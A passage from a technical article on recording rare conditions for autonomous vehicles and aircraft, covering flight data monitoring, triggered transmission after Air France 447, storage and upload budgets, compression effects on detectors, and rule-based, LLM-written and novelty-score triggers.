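- one that mostly matched one cluster but had the flap setting of another and climbed out low

An ordinary mixture model fitted to all the data found 12 of the 14. It missed the flight with the mismatched flaps and one of the early flap changes.

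Zhao and colleagues compared their method only with another mixture model, so it is hard to tell how many of these flights threshold events would have missed. The FAA's sample list already includes early flap retraction, a slow initial climb and a high climb speed, so an airline with well-chosen limits might have caught several of them. The flight with the mismatched flaps is the one most likely to have needed clustering to find. All the flights in the dataset ended safely, so the outliers are unusual but not proven hazards.

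The finding with the widest reach came from the three clusters rather than the outliers. An expert from the airline saw two peaks in pitch and vertical speed in two of the clusters, which suggests that pilots tended to raise the nose in two stages. These flights had normal scores because the pattern was common across the fleet, so a search for outliers will miss a bad habit that enough pilots share.

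A novel operating condition can become common, as the canopied scooters did. After a few batches, it would form its own cluster and disappear from the list of outliers, so engineers should review every new cluster as well as the outliers.

In *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones*, Tan, Minn and colleagues (2025) combine rules with clustering. Their system flags a reading if it breaks any of 44 rules or if most of five statistical models classify it as abnormal. They extracted some rules from flight logs, with separate rules for phases such as take-off and landing, and added others from experts, such as a two-second limit for the drone to respond to a command. In simulated flights with six types of fault, the system detected 93.84% of anomalies, with a false positive rate of 2.33%.

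Even this low rate would be too high for a recorder with a small upload allowance. If 2.33% of the example fleet's 9 million 20-second stretches each month caused false alarms, the fleet would record about 210,000 unwanted clips a month, over four times its allowance for triggered clips (illustrative figures).

### Triggered transmission after Air France 447

Flight data monitoring works only if the airline recovers the recorder. On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers found some wreckage within days but did not recover the flight recorders until 2011, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The search cost about $40 million.

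In autumn 2009, the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, started to look for better ways to recover flight data. An international group met that October and November to compare the cost of each solution with the benefit it would have brought in past searches, according to the BEA's *Flight Data Recovery Working Group Final Report*. A later group studied one of the solutions, described in the BEA's *Triggered Transmission of Flight Data*. Software on the aircraft monitors the flight parameters for signs of an emergency. If it detects one, the aircraft transmits data until the emergency ends or the aircraft hits the surface. It could also send buffered data from the moments before the emergency.

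The BEA group mainly wanted to locate wreckage at sea or in remote areas, for which a few position reports may be enough. But the US National Transportation Safety Board proposed sending data from the trigger until the end of the flight, plus as much as possible from before the trigger, according to *Avionics and Aviation Communications Systems*, a report from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU. The alternative is for every aircraft to transmit continuously, which the ITU says takes relatively little bandwidth per aircraft but the most worldwide.

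The BEA group decided that a trigger should detect as close as possible to 100% of upcoming catastrophes and rarely transmit unnecessarily. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the group studied accidents, incidents and normal flights and concluded in 2011 that reliable criteria were achievable. After investigating the crash, the BEA called on regulators to require triggered transmission as soon as possible for passenger flights over sea or remote areas.

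Catastrophes are so rare that nuisance transmissions can far outnumber those from real emergencies, even when the nuisance rate is low. As an illustration, suppose that one flight in a million ends in catastrophe, and that a trigger detects 90% of catastrophes but also transmits on one normal flight in 10,000. Over ten million flights, it would detect 9 of 10 catastrophes and transmit about 1,000 times unnecessarily, so fewer than 1% of its transmissions would come from a real emergency.

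The trigger also has to leave enough time to send the data. A later specification circulated by ICAO (2015) has separate sections on nuisance triggers, automatic cancellation and persistence time, which is how long a condition must last before the trigger acts. A longer persistence time filters out brief disturbances but leaves the aircraft less time to transmit.

### What carries over to learned components

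Developers of learned components can adopt much of the airlines' procedure, including severity levels, validation and the monthly review. They should also document every change to an event definition, because the FAA warns that trends lose value if they mix old and new definitions. An airline can solve this by applying the new definition to its stored flights, but a car that kept only triggered clips has discarded the rest of its data, so a new trigger works only from the day the developers install it.

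Recording flights in full also lets an airline calculate how often an event occurs, for example that 30 of 400 approaches were rushed. If a car saves clips only when a trigger fires, engineers can't tell from 30 clips how often the car met the same condition without recording it.

The BEA group's use of both accidents and normal flights is a good model for testing on-board triggers. Engineers can use recordings of ordinary driving to measure how often a trigger fires unnecessarily. To measure how often it detects a condition, however, they need recorded examples of that condition. Past accidents supply examples of emergencies, but novel conditions by definition have few or no recordings, so engineers can know a trigger's detection rate only for conditions like those already found.

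The greatest difference is that flight parameters normally include neither camera images nor a model's internal outputs. Flight data monitoring detects unusual flying, so it can miss a condition in which the detector fails if the pilots fly through it normally. On the approach to the sand-covered runway, the detector found nothing for two seconds, but if the pilots flew well, the aircraft's speed, path and flap settings were all normal. No threshold event would occur, and a clustering model would group the flight with thousands of others.

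An airline could close part of this gap by recording the detector's outputs as extra parameters, in line with EASA's objective that applicants record the results of the monitors. For example, storing two hundred four-byte numbers ten times a second would add about 58 megabytes to a two-hour flight. The airline could then define an event as any landing on which the detector found no runway for more than one second below 500 feet. The sandy approach would meet this definition if the two seconds fell below that height. To learn that sand was the cause, an analyst would still need a camera image or would have to ask the crew before the airline deleted their details.

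## Working out how much data can be stored and sent

Storing a runway detector's outputs adds only a few dozen megabytes to a flight, but camera images take up far more space. To work out how many images to keep, a developer can draw up a data budget. She lists every signal with its data rate, adds up the rates, and compares the total with four limits: the space on the vehicle's drive, the amount of data that can be written to the drive before it wears out, the capacity of the upload link, and the number of clips that people can label. The tightest of these limits determines what the recorder can usefully keep.

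### Adding up the sensors

A camera's raw data rate is

pixels per frame × frames per second × bytes per pixel.

The table shows an invented set of sensors that produces the example fleet's 1 gigabyte a second.

| Signal | Calculation | Megabytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cameras | 3 million pixels × 30 frames a second × 1 byte, for each camera | 990 |
| 1 lidar | 45.6 megabits a second | 5.7 |
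| 5 radars | 0.1 megabytes a second each | 0.5 |
| Detector outputs, including low-confidence candidates | 100 candidates × 20 bytes × 330 frames a second | 0.7 |
| Vehicle signals | 50 signals × 2 bytes × 10 readings a second | 0.001 |
| Total | | about 1,000 |

Zhang, Sleder and colleagues (2026) cite this lidar rate for a 64-beam unit in *Impact of Data Compression on Downstream AI Tasks*, a study of remote driving over 5G.

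Published totals are of the same order of magnitude. *The Smart Black Box* (Yao and Atkins, 2019) puts the raw data from an autonomous vehicle at up to 1 gigabyte a second. *A Data-Driven Novelty Score for Diverse In-Vehicle Data Recording* (Reis, Ransiek and colleagues, 2025) gives up to 20 gigabits (2.5 gigabytes) a second for test vehicles. That figure comes from *CoCar NextGen* (Heinrich, Zipfl and colleagues, 2024), which describes a research car and assumes that every sensor and other device fills its network link. The car's nine cameras would produce only about 0.9 gigabytes a second at their listed resolutions and frame rates, assuming one byte per pixel. The 20-gigabit figure is therefore safe for designing the network, but it would overstate the storage needed.

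Production cars may already exceed the example fleet's rate. Notes from an event held by the carmaker Rivian, posted on the note-taking site Coconote, list 55 megapixels of cameras on its current R1 model. A Coconote transcript of the event gives 65 megapixels for the platform planned from late 2026. At an assumed 30 frames a second and one byte per pixel, these cameras would produce about 1.7 and 2.0 gigabytes a second, respectively. Electrek (2025) reported that the new platform's computer can process 5 billion pixels a second, but this figure is computing capacity, not camera output. Rivian intends to collect only some of the data. According to Fortune (2025), its chief executive described a data policy that picks out important and interesting events for training.

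### Finding the tightest limit

Each vehicle in the example fleet drives 50 hours a month and produces 180 terabytes of raw data. Its 50 clips cover 0.56% of that time and hold 1 terabyte, or 10 gigabytes if the recorder compresses them at 100:1. These figures and the rest of the calculation are illustrative.

The ring buffer must hold the start of a clip until the recorder can copy it. If the drive accepts data at least as fast as the sensors produce them, the buffer needs

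sensor rate × (clip length + any delay after the clip ends).

For a 20-second clip and a trigger that fires before the clip ends, this comes to 20 gigabytes of working memory. If a slower analysis fires the trigger 30 seconds after the clip ends, the buffer needs 50 gigabytes. A drive that writes half a gigabyte a second takes 40 seconds to copy the clip, so even with an immediate trigger the buffer must hold 40 gigabytes to keep the last frames from being overwritten before they are copied. Compressing the data before they enter the buffer would let 18 gigabytes hold half an hour, but the raw images would be gone by the time a trigger fired.

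The buffer's location matters because flash memory wears out as the recorder writes to it. Suppose the vehicle has a 1-terabyte drive rated for 600 terabytes of writing. If the ring buffer is on the drive, the drive reaches that rating in a little over three months. If the buffer is in working memory and only the clips go to the drive, the drive would take 50 years to reach its rating, even if the clips are raw.

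The upload link is much more limiting. Zhang and colleagues report that upload speeds on commercial 5G networks in the United States were under 10 megabits a second in almost 70% of measurements and under 40 in 90%. Downloads were 8 to 15 times as fast, because operators design their networks for smartphones, which mostly receive data. At 10 megabits a second, 50 raw clips would take 222 hours to upload, but the vehicle drives only 50 hours a month. The compressed clips would take 2.2 hours.

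The last limit is the time annotators have to label clips. If outlining every person and vehicle in a clip takes two hours, and the annotators have a total of 2,400 hours a month, they can label 1,200 of the fleet's 50,000 clips. Rivian describes a system that labels incoming data automatically, which would raise this number. But an automatic labeller trained on similar data might also miss the person behind the mattress.

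| Limit | Raw clips per vehicle per month | Clips at 100:1 per vehicle per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1-terabyte drive, emptied monthly | 50 | 5,000 |
| 600 terabytes of writing, spread over ten years | 250 | All 9,000 stretches of driving |
| 5 hours of upload at 10 megabits a second | 1 | 112 |
| 1,200 labelled clips for the whole fleet | 1 | 1 |

If clips are sent raw, the link and the annotators limit the amount of labelled data about equally. Compressing the clips makes labelling by far the tightest limit, so a faster connection alone would not produce more labelled data. Uploading 50 clips per vehicle still makes sense if engineers can search them for the few worth labelling. The allowance also leaves some room for poor connections.

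An aircraft that records throughout each flight, as EASA's guidance suggests, would produce 7.2 terabytes on a two-hour flight with the same sensors, or 72 gigabytes after 100:1 compression. Sending the compressed data during a 45-minute stop would require a steady 213 megabits a second. But if the aircraft makes four such flights a day and maintenance staff collect the data every 20 days, the compressed recordings come to 5.8 terabytes, which would fit on one of the eight 7.68-terabyte drives in CoCar NextGen. Collecting the data by hand, as airlines already do with flight parameters, therefore remains practical.

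### Choosing what to keep

A developer can also save space by storing other data, such as feature vectors, instead of images. A feature vector is a list of numbers that a neural network computes to summarise an image or part of one. The sizes below are illustrative figures for the example fleet.

| Format | Size of a 20-second clip | What an engineer can do later |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | 20 gigabytes | Rerun the old model exactly, run a new one, view and label the scene |
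| Compressed video and thinned lidar data | 200 megabytes | View and label the scene; run a new model, with some risk that compression changes the result |
| Feature vectors, one per camera frame | 68 megabytes | Search for similar scenes; retrain the later layers of the same network |
| Model outputs only | 13 megabytes | Study what the old model reported and compare it with the driver's actions |

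Only the first two formats let her run a new model that takes images as input. If the car had kept only the detector's outputs for the mattress scene, she couldn't tell whether the next version of the detector would recognise the person.

Feature vectors can take nearly as much space as the images they describe. Reis and colleagues computed 2,560 numbers for each image patch of 64 by 64 pixels. At four bytes per number, the vector takes about 10 kilobytes, while the patch takes 12 in uncompressed colour. Vectors are more useful when the recorder stores them at intervals throughout a drive. One vector a second from the front camera would take 1.8 gigabytes for a month's 50 hours of driving. An engineer who had found one mattress could then search all 50 hours for similar scenes, including those that no trigger captured, although she would have no images to check those matches.

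Whatever the format, each clip needs the model version, the calibration and synchronised timestamps, which take up very little space. Without the model version, an engineer might spend days on an error that a later release has already fixed. Engineers also need the version to interpret feature vectors, because retraining can change what each number represents.

Calibration describes where each sensor is and which way it points. A one-degree error in direction shifts an object 30 metres away by about half a metre, which could place the lidar points from a pedestrian's shins beside the mattress in the camera image. Poor synchronisation has a similar effect. At 50 km/h, a car travels 0.7 metres in 50 milliseconds, so a camera and a lidar whose clocks differ by that much will record the person in different positions relative to the car. CoCar NextGen avoids this by synchronising its sensors over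 the network to a clock set by satellite navigation.

### How compression changes a model's output

The 100:1 compression ratio in the example is demanding. *Smart Black Box 2.0* (Feng, Yao and Atkins, 2021) reports that BDD100K, a public collection of driving videos, stores 120 million frames in about 1,800 gigabytes. That is 15 kilobytes a frame, or a ratio of about 61:1 for an image of 1280 by 720 pixels at one byte per pixel. At 100:1, the example's cameras would produce 9.9 megabytes a second, and the uncompressed lidar data would make up about a third of the total. To reach 100:1 overall, the recorder also has to thin out the lidar points.

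Such ratios require lossy compression, which permanently discards information. *Machine vision-aware quality metrics for compressed image and video assessment* (2024) points out that the developers of common standards such as JPEG, H.264 and H.265 optimised them for visual quality. A detector may still need details whose loss a human viewer would not notice.

Yao and Atkins measured this effect on images from a racing simulator. They treated each model's output on the original images as the truth, then checked how well the model reproduced it after JPEG compression. At quality 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the object detector Mask R-CNN had an average precision of 0.67–0.74, depending on the type of traffic event. (Average precision is a score of up to 1 that is lowered by both missed objects and false detections.) At quality 0.1, it fell to 0.28–0.38. DeepLabV2, a segmentation model that assigns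 a class to every pixel, was more robust. It kept the same class for 88–91% of pixels at quality 0.5 and 78–80% at quality 0.1. Yao and Atkins suggest that compression destroys the features of individual objects but preserves more of the image as a whole.

Zhang and colleagues found losses on real data too when they ran BEVFusion, a model that combines camera and lidar data, on 81 samples from the nuScenes driving dataset. With cameras alone, stronger compression particularly reduced the detection of pedestrians and motorcycles. When they merged lidar points into larger cells, detection of traffic cones and pedestrians fell most. The sample is small, and they did not retrain the model on compressed data, which might have recovered some of the loss. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) also found that H.265 video degraded detection far more than H.264, and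 that bicycles became nearly undetectable in low-quality H.265 video.

These results suggest that compression could be a problem for the mattress clip, in which only two shins and some fingers show that a person is there. If a new detector misses the person in the compressed video, the engineer can't tell whether the detector failed or compression removed the fingers. She can check by running the original model on the compressed clip and comparing its outputs with those stored on the car. If they differ, compression may have caused the miss. Keeping one raw frame a second from the front camera would also help, and would add 60 megabytes to each of the example fleet's clips.

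### The Smart Black Box

Instead of compressing every clip equally, a recorder can spend more space on the frames it considers valuable. Yao and Atkins built an early design of this kind. Their Smart Black Box looks for four events in highway traffic: another car cutting in, hard braking, a cut-in that leaves too little room (a "conflict"), and a crash. It bases the value of a frame on the rarity of the event:

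value = −log₂(probability of the event),

scaled so that a crash has a value of 1. Normal driving made up 92% of frames in their simulated data and received a value of 0.009. Hard braking, at 3.5%, received 0.37, and conflicts, at 0.15%, received 0.72. For cut-ins, the value also rises as the gap gets smaller.

The recorder then groups frames into buffers of up to 60 seconds. It starts with about two seconds of earlier data for context, adds frames that are valuable or similar to those already in the buffer, and closes the buffer after about three seconds without a new event. Next, it chooses a JPEG quality d between 0 and 1 for each frame. In the simpler version of the method, it minimises

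storage cost at quality d − k × value × d,

where k sets how much storage a unit of value is worth. A valuable frame justifies a high quality, while an ordinary one ends up near zero. To preserve the lead-up and the aftermath, the method also raises the value of frames close to an event. The full version instead penalises sudden changes in quality, but it took up to 24.6 seconds to solve for one buffer.

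When the drive is full, the recorder deletes the lowest-value buffer, with a slight preference for keeping recent ones. Yao and Atkins compared this rule with first-in-first-out storage, which deletes the oldest data. They used the same compression for both and tested them on just over three hours of simulated driving.

| Frames kept within 500 megabytes | In the full drive | Value-ranked | First-in-first-out |
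|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 106,230 | 21,135 | 31,207 |
| Cut-in | 2,955 | 1,182 | 738 |
| Hard braking | 5,865 | 1,599 | 1,719 |
| Conflict | 541 | 541 | 113 |

Value ranking saved every conflict frame but fewer hard-braking frames than the simpler rule, because some cut-ins ranked higher. It would therefore be more likely to discard the mattress clip, which the recorder would label only as hard braking.

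The compression worked as intended. Average precision for detection on event frames was 0.74 to 0.80, compared with 0.67 to 0.74 at a fixed quality of 0.5, and the whole recording took up about a quarter less space. On normal frames, average precision was only 0.47.

Both the traffic and the images were simulated, and the recorder identified every event perfectly. The simulated traffic was also far more dangerous than real traffic. The recording car crashed in 4,799 of the 10,000 drives used to estimate the probabilities, each of which lasted at most ten minutes.

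Feng and colleagues tested a successor on more than 100 hours of real dashcam video that combined ordinary driving with 500 clips of traffic accidents. It replaced the fixed event rules with two models. One scored how abnormal the motion of other road users looked, and the other estimated the type of accident, with rarer types given higher values. With 3.125 gigabytes of storage, ranking by value kept 1,706 of the 16,768 accident frames, compared with 962 for first-in-first-out storage.

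The compression step was less successful. It reduced the normal frames from 427 to 65.5 gigabytes, but it shrank the accident frames almost as much, from 1.76 to 0.33 gigabytes. When Feng and colleagues gave the recorder the correct labels instead of the models' estimates, the total size of the accident frames rose from 0.5% to 6.6% of that of the normal frames. The weakness was therefore in recognising accidents. Feng and colleagues show two failures in which the recorder heavily compressed an accident where something partly hid the object involved, much as the mattress hides the pedestrian.

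A novel condition may not look like an accident, so this recorder could treat the canopied scooters as normal traffic, store clips of them at low quality and delete those clips first. A developer who adopts the design can limit this loss by setting a minimum quality for every clip and exempting the random clips from value-based compression and deletion.

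## Triggers based on rules, interventions and disagreement

The Smart Black Box looks for four kinds of traffic event that its designers chose in advance. Most on-board triggers are simpler. They compare a signal with a limit, detect human intervention, or check one estimate against another. They need no model of ordinary driving, so they take little computing power and are easy to explain. In their paper on collecting vehicle data, Reis and colleagues call a trigger rule-based if it applies logical conditions to raw signals, semantic if it looks for a recognisable thing such as a person, and error-based if it reacts to a difference between expected and observed behaviour.

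### Limits, takeovers and faults

A hard-braking trigger fires when deceleration stays above a limit for a set time, such as 4 metres per second squared for 0.3 seconds. It fired for the mattress, but it also fires whenever a driver reacts late to a red light and brakes that hard, and it misses any hazard to which the driver responds gently or not at all.

Swerving is harder to define. Sideways acceleration equals speed multiplied by turning rate, and a car that takes a roundabout with a 15-metre radius at 30 km/h reaches 4.6 metres per second squared. A limit on sideways acceleration low enough to catch most swerves would therefore also trigger recording at many roundabouts. A better rule triggers when the car turns sharply one way and then back within about two seconds. This catches drivers who steer around debris or a wobbling cyclist, but not those who stop instead.

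A takeover trigger fires when the driver brakes, steers or switches off an automated function. It relies on the judgement of someone watching the road, but drivers take over for many ordinary reasons, such as leaving a motorway. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,793 takeovers in 162.1 hours of everyday driving by 150 people, or about 11 an hour. At that rate, the example fleet would produce about 550,000 takeovers a month, more than 11 times its allowance for triggered clips (an illustrative figure). The trigger therefore needs another condition, such as hard braking within one second of the takeover. Small logs can help to interpret takeovers that don't meet it. For example, Tesla's cars periodically upload files that include Autopilot settings and whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Radical Scope of Tesla's Data Hoard*.

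Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model could predict a driver's takeover. They withheld all signals of the takeover and ended each stretch of data before the takeover began. Every model scored close to the base rate, little better than guessing from how common takeovers are. Predicting takeovers therefore can't replace the ring buffer.

A fault trigger fires on an error code, for instance when a camera stops delivering frames. An ODD-exit trigger fires when a measured condition, such as rainfall, leaves its permitted range. Both reuse checks that the software already performs. The fault trigger misses cases where the camera works but the detector misreads its images. The ODD-exit trigger can't react to a parameter that the ODD doesn't include, such as how much of a pedestrian is visible.

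### One estimate against another

The software compares two sensors by matching the objects they detect, and the trigger fires if an object appears in one sensor's output but not the other's for, say, half a second. In the mattress scene, a lidar would show something upright crossing the road while the camera-based detector outputs nothing, so the trigger would fire even if the driver never braked. Stray radar reflections cause false alarms, and the trigger doesn't fire when both sensors miss or misread an object.

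A developer who removes a sensor can no longer use its disagreement with other sensors as a trigger. Tesla used disagreement between camera and radar this way, but its head of AI, Andrej Karpathy, explained in the same 2021 talk that new cars no longer had radar because it had begun to "contribute noise". TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) describes the talk. Rivian, by contrast, will use its cars with lidar to collect reference measurements for training, according to Quartr's *Rivian Automotive (RIVN) AI and Autonomy Day summary*.

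Comparing two models' outputs on the same images can also reveal errors, but only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each model detects a mostly hidden pedestrian half the time. They disagree in half of the encounters if their errors are independent (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), but never if they always miss the same pedestrians. Models trained on the same data are likely to be closer to the second case, because both lack examples of the same unusual situations, such as a pedestrian behind a mattress.

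A flicker trigger needs the output of only one detector. The software counts how often a detection appears and disappears while the object should remain in view, and might fire after three changes in a second. Flicker often occurs when the detector's confidence in an object is near its threshold. In the mattress scene, the output changes only once, from nothing to a traffic sign, so this trigger would fire only if it also monitored candidates below the threshold.

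The software can also store each road user's predicted position three seconds ahead, then measure how far off the prediction was. The error is large if a pedestrian who was predicted to wait at the kerb steps out. This check misses objects that the detector never found, because there are no predictions for them. A related check covers some of these cases. If a pedestrian is first detected 15 metres ahead on an open street, the detector should have found her earlier. That check could flag the mattress clip once the person becomes recognisable at the kerb.

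In shadow mode, a model makes predictions or plans on live inputs without controlling the car. According to TechTalks, Tesla compared a new network's output with the older network, the radar and the driver's behaviour. If a planner in shadow mode would have continued at 45 km/h while the driver slowed to 20 km/h, the model may have missed something, or the driver may have been looking for a parking space. The comparison is clearest in the first second or two, because after that the car is in a position the model would not have chosen. The comparison also misses every case in which the driver makes the same mistake as the model.

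### Tesla's trigger campaigns

By mid-2021, Tesla's fleet was running 221 hand-written triggers, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*. TechTalks reports that the team took four months to develop them. The triggers covered inconsistent detections as well as scenes that engineers expected to be difficult, such as cars with objects on the roof and tunnel entrances and exits.

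Tesla used the triggers in a loop: it deployed a network in shadow mode, observed its predictions and adjusted the triggers to collect more of the cases the network got wrong. Engineers turned wrong predictions into tests, added similar examples to the training data and retrained the network. After seven rounds, the dataset contained one million 10-second videos with six billion labelled objects and took up 1.5 petabytes. That averages 1.5 gigabytes per video, or 150 megabytes a second, about 15 times the rate of the example fleet's compressed clips. NVIDIA, which supplied the processors for Tesla's training computer, claimed that the network ran through these scenes until it made no mistakes. The claim covers only scenes Tesla had already collected.

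A separate effort on stop signs produced tens of thousands of new examples, according to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI. A targeted campaign can evidently find many more cases of a known problem, but hand-written triggers, like the airlines' event definitions, cover only what somebody has thought of. For example, Dynamically Typed suggested a 222nd trigger, for switched-off traffic lights on the back of a moving truck.

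Tesla's patent *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025) describes a way to build such triggers quickly. Tesla first applied for it in 2018, and the European Patent Office granted it in May 2025. The patent describes options but does not show which of them Tesla uses.

Suppose an engineer wants pictures of tyres lying in the road. She collects a small set of examples, perhaps 100 to 1,000, and runs them through the network that the cars already use. She takes the feature vector f that an intermediate layer computes for each image and trains a small classifier on these vectors. In its simplest form, the classifier calculates

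score = w · f + b,

where w is a list of weights, w · f is the sum of each number in f multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. If the score exceeds a threshold, the car keeps the data. Because the main network has already computed f, the extra work is small. With 2,560 weights of four bytes each, a trigger would take up about 10 kilobytes (an illustrative figure), so the company can send it to cars without replacing their driving software. The patent gives cobblestone roads as an example and claims that images could begin to arrive within minutes.

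The engineer can add conditions to a trigger. For example, the car can save tunnel scenes only at dawn and dusk, or a trigger can fire at most once every 30 minutes and only after 20 minutes of driving. Limiting how often a trigger fires prevents one long cobbled street from filling the upload allowance. A car might store 50 to 100 classifiers and run 20 to 40 at a time, with the tunnel classifier active only near tunnels.

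A classifier trained on 100 examples will miss tyres seen from unusual angles. In the patent, therefore, if enough cars report a tyre at one place, the server can request images from others nearby even when their scores are low. These extra images are valuable because they include the views that the classifier failed to recognise.

The method has two drawbacks for finding novel conditions. It needs examples to start with, so an engineer with only one clip of a mattress would have to stage or search for more. She must also retrain the triggers if retraining changes what the numbers in f represent.

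### What companies described in 2025

Recent company accounts describe the same basic approach at a larger scale. In October 2025, Tesla's vice-president of AI claimed that its fleet could supply 500 years of driving data a day and that triggers captured rare cases such as complex intersections, according to Merritt's (2025) summary of his presentation. Five hundred years is about 4.4 million hours, so a condition with an illustrative rate of once per 1,000 hours would occur about 4,400 times a day. The fleet would encounter the condition often, but those occurrences would be very hard to pick out from the rest of the data.

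Rivian claims that its cars tag data before sending it to the company's servers for automatic labelling. According to Quartr's summary, the device is called an Autonomy Data Recorder and uses "real-world triggers". To judge such triggers, an outsider would need to know how many target scenes they miss and how many unwanted clips they save.

*US 12,394,262 B2* (USPTO, 2025), a patent from August 2025, describes a system in which triggers have priorities for uploading data. If the priority is high enough, the system instructs the autonomous vehicle to stop driving and process the data. A robotaxi operator might accept this between passengers, but the owner of a private car would not.

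### Letting a language model write the trigger

Writing hundreds of triggers by hand takes specialists a long time. In the 2021 talk, Karpathy doubted that software could take over the task, because general triggers would not represent the ways a network fails. A person has to identify specific difficulties, such as tunnel exits.

Reis, Rigoll and colleagues (2026), in *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection*, automate a narrower step. An engineer still decides what to look for, and a large language model translates her request into a trigger. The model may not write arbitrary code. It has to use a small language in which a trigger combines predicates, each of which is a yes-or-no test on the latest sensor data and vehicle signals. An engineer looking for unexplained braking might receive something like this, assuming that the developers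 have supplied a predicate for deceleration:

```
TRIGGER UnexplainedBraking (frequency=10) {
  PREDICATE(deceleration, > 4)
  NOT PREDICATE(detect, class="person")
}
```

The trigger runs ten times a second and fires if the car is braking hard and the detector detects no person. It would fire on the mattress clip unless the detector found another pedestrian on the pavement. The engineer could reduce that risk by having the trigger check for people only in front of the car.

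The language model writes the trigger as a structured text file before anything is sent to the vehicle. On board, each predicate corresponds to prewritten code that meets limits on safety and computing time. One component caches the latest signals, another evaluates each trigger when relevant new data arrive, and a third schedules the triggers and monitors the computer's load. If any trigger fires, the recorder saves the cache and the names of the active triggers.

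The paper's text mentions AND, OR and NOT, but the printed grammar has no symbol for OR, so an engineer who wants to trigger on either of two conditions would have to write two triggers. A predicate can use only the most recent values, so its code would have to store earlier ones to detect flicker. To save the seconds before an event, the recorder would need a ring buffer as well as the cache.

Reis and colleagues tested the approach on 35 hand-labelled images from the BDD100K driving dataset, with requests such as "Find me pedestrians when its snowy." They compared it with plain code generated by the same language model and with a vision-language model prompted directly with each image and the request. They generated each trigger twice to see how much the result varied.

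| Measure | Restricted language | Plain code | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of matching images found (recall) | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Similarity of two versions, by longest matching passages | 0.97 | 0.39 | Not applicable |
| Similarity, by number of edits | 0.96 | 0.51 | Not applicable |
| Similarity, by meaning | 0.92 | 0.80 | Not applicable |
| Running time | Shortest | Longer | Longest |

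The restricted language had lower recall than plain code but was faster and more consistent. If these recall rates held in the example fleet, triggers in the restricted language would capture 33 of the 50 monthly occurrences, compared with 38 for plain code (illustrative figures). The consistency scores are less impressive than they look, because a fixed format leaves little room for variation and two identical triggers can both be wrong. The test used 35 still images, so it can't show how the triggers would perform on braking, swerving or takeovers.

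Reis and colleagues acknowledge that detection depends mainly on the perception models behind the predicates. The trigger has to find the person first, so a request for "people carrying large objects" would fail on the mattress clip for the same reason the car's own detector did.

### Setting a threshold for the example fleet

However an engineer writes a trigger, she has to choose how readily it fires. If the example fleet's triggers make one decision a second, they make 180 million decisions a month. Its allowance of 48,000 triggered clips therefore permits an alarm rate of

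48,000 ÷ 180,000,000 ≈ 0.027%.

This is about one alarm per vehicle per hour of driving. At 30 decisions a second, the permitted alarm rate would be 0.0009%. A glitch in a single frame could use up a clip, which is a good reason to require a condition to persist for a few frames.

At 80% trigger recall, the fleet captures 40 of the month's 50 occurrences. A reviewer has to go through 1,200 clips for each occurrence she finds, which would take 6 hours and 40 minutes at normal speed. The table compares this setting with two others. All of these figures, including the alarm counts, are illustrative.

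| Threshold | Alarms a month | Occurrences that cause an alarm | Clips uploaded | Occurrences captured | Clips per find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 480,000 | 48 | 48,000, chosen at random from the alarms | About 5 | 10,000 |
| Matched to the allowance | 48,000 | 40 | 48,000 | 40 | 1,200 |
| Strict | 9,600 | 20 | 9,600 | 20 | 480 |

The loose threshold detects the most occurrences but captures the fewest, because the vehicles have to discard nine out of ten alarms. The strict threshold halves the number of finds but saves reviewers time, so it could be the better choice if reviewer time is the main constraint.

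To find the matched threshold, the developers can let every vehicle calculate the score for a month and count how often each value occurs, without saving clips. They then choose the value that the score exceeds in 0.027% of seconds. Only about 11 of the 40,000 seconds in the fleet's random clips each month would exceed the threshold, which is too few to estimate it well from those clips alone. The 80% recall is an assumption that the counts can't confirm.

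If several triggers share the allowance, each one has to be stricter. With eight triggers and equal shares, each vehicle can save six clips per trigger a month, and the permitted rate for each trigger falls to about 0.003% of decisions. The developers can relax the threshold somewhat, though, because an alarm that lasts three seconds counts as three decisions but needs only one clip.

### When nothing disagrees

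If the score never rises, no threshold will trigger a recording. Suppose a driverless car relies on cameras alone, and a person with a mattress is standing still at the kerb. The detector classifies the person as a traffic sign with high confidence in every frame, so the car keeps its speed and passes a metre away.

None of the triggers fires, although the person might have stepped into the road. The car doesn't brake or swerve, and it has no driver who could take over or whose actions could be compared with the model's. The conditions are within the ODD, and every component is working. No other sensor's readings conflict with the camera images, and a second network trained on the same data would probably detect a sign too. The detection doesn't flicker, and the object's position matches the software's prediction for a sign. To capture the scene, the recorder would need to save a random clip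 at the right moment or use a score that measures how far the image lies from the training data, regardless of the detector's output.

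## Triggers based on novelty scores

A novelty score depends on existing data, not on the detector's output, so it can be high even when the detector is confident and no other system in the car gives a conflicting result. For example, the detector may classify a person at the kerb as a traffic sign, but the novelty score can still be high because the person's legs look unlike anything in existing images of traffic signs.

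### From an image to a distance

The recorder runs the image, or a crop around one object, through a neural network and takes a feature vector from one of its layers. Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly because almost every pixel changes once the car has moved a metre, even on the same street. The recorder measures the distance between the new vector and a summary of the vectors from past data, and keeps the clip if the distance exceeds a threshold. A simple summary consists of the past vectors' mean and their covariance, which describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together.

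Euclidean distance to the mean can be misleading when features are correlated. Suppose feature x measures how clearly an image crop shows a person's legs, and feature y measures how clearly it shows the torso. Across past pedestrians, both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because legs and torso both usually appear more clearly when the person is closer.

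Now two new pedestrians appear. One is close to the car, at (2, 2). The other is carrying a large box in front of the chest, at (1, −1). The box carrier is nearer to the mean in plain distance, but past pedestrians lie mostly along the line where x equals y. Two new features take this into account:

a = (x + y) ÷ √2 and b = (x − y) ÷ √2.

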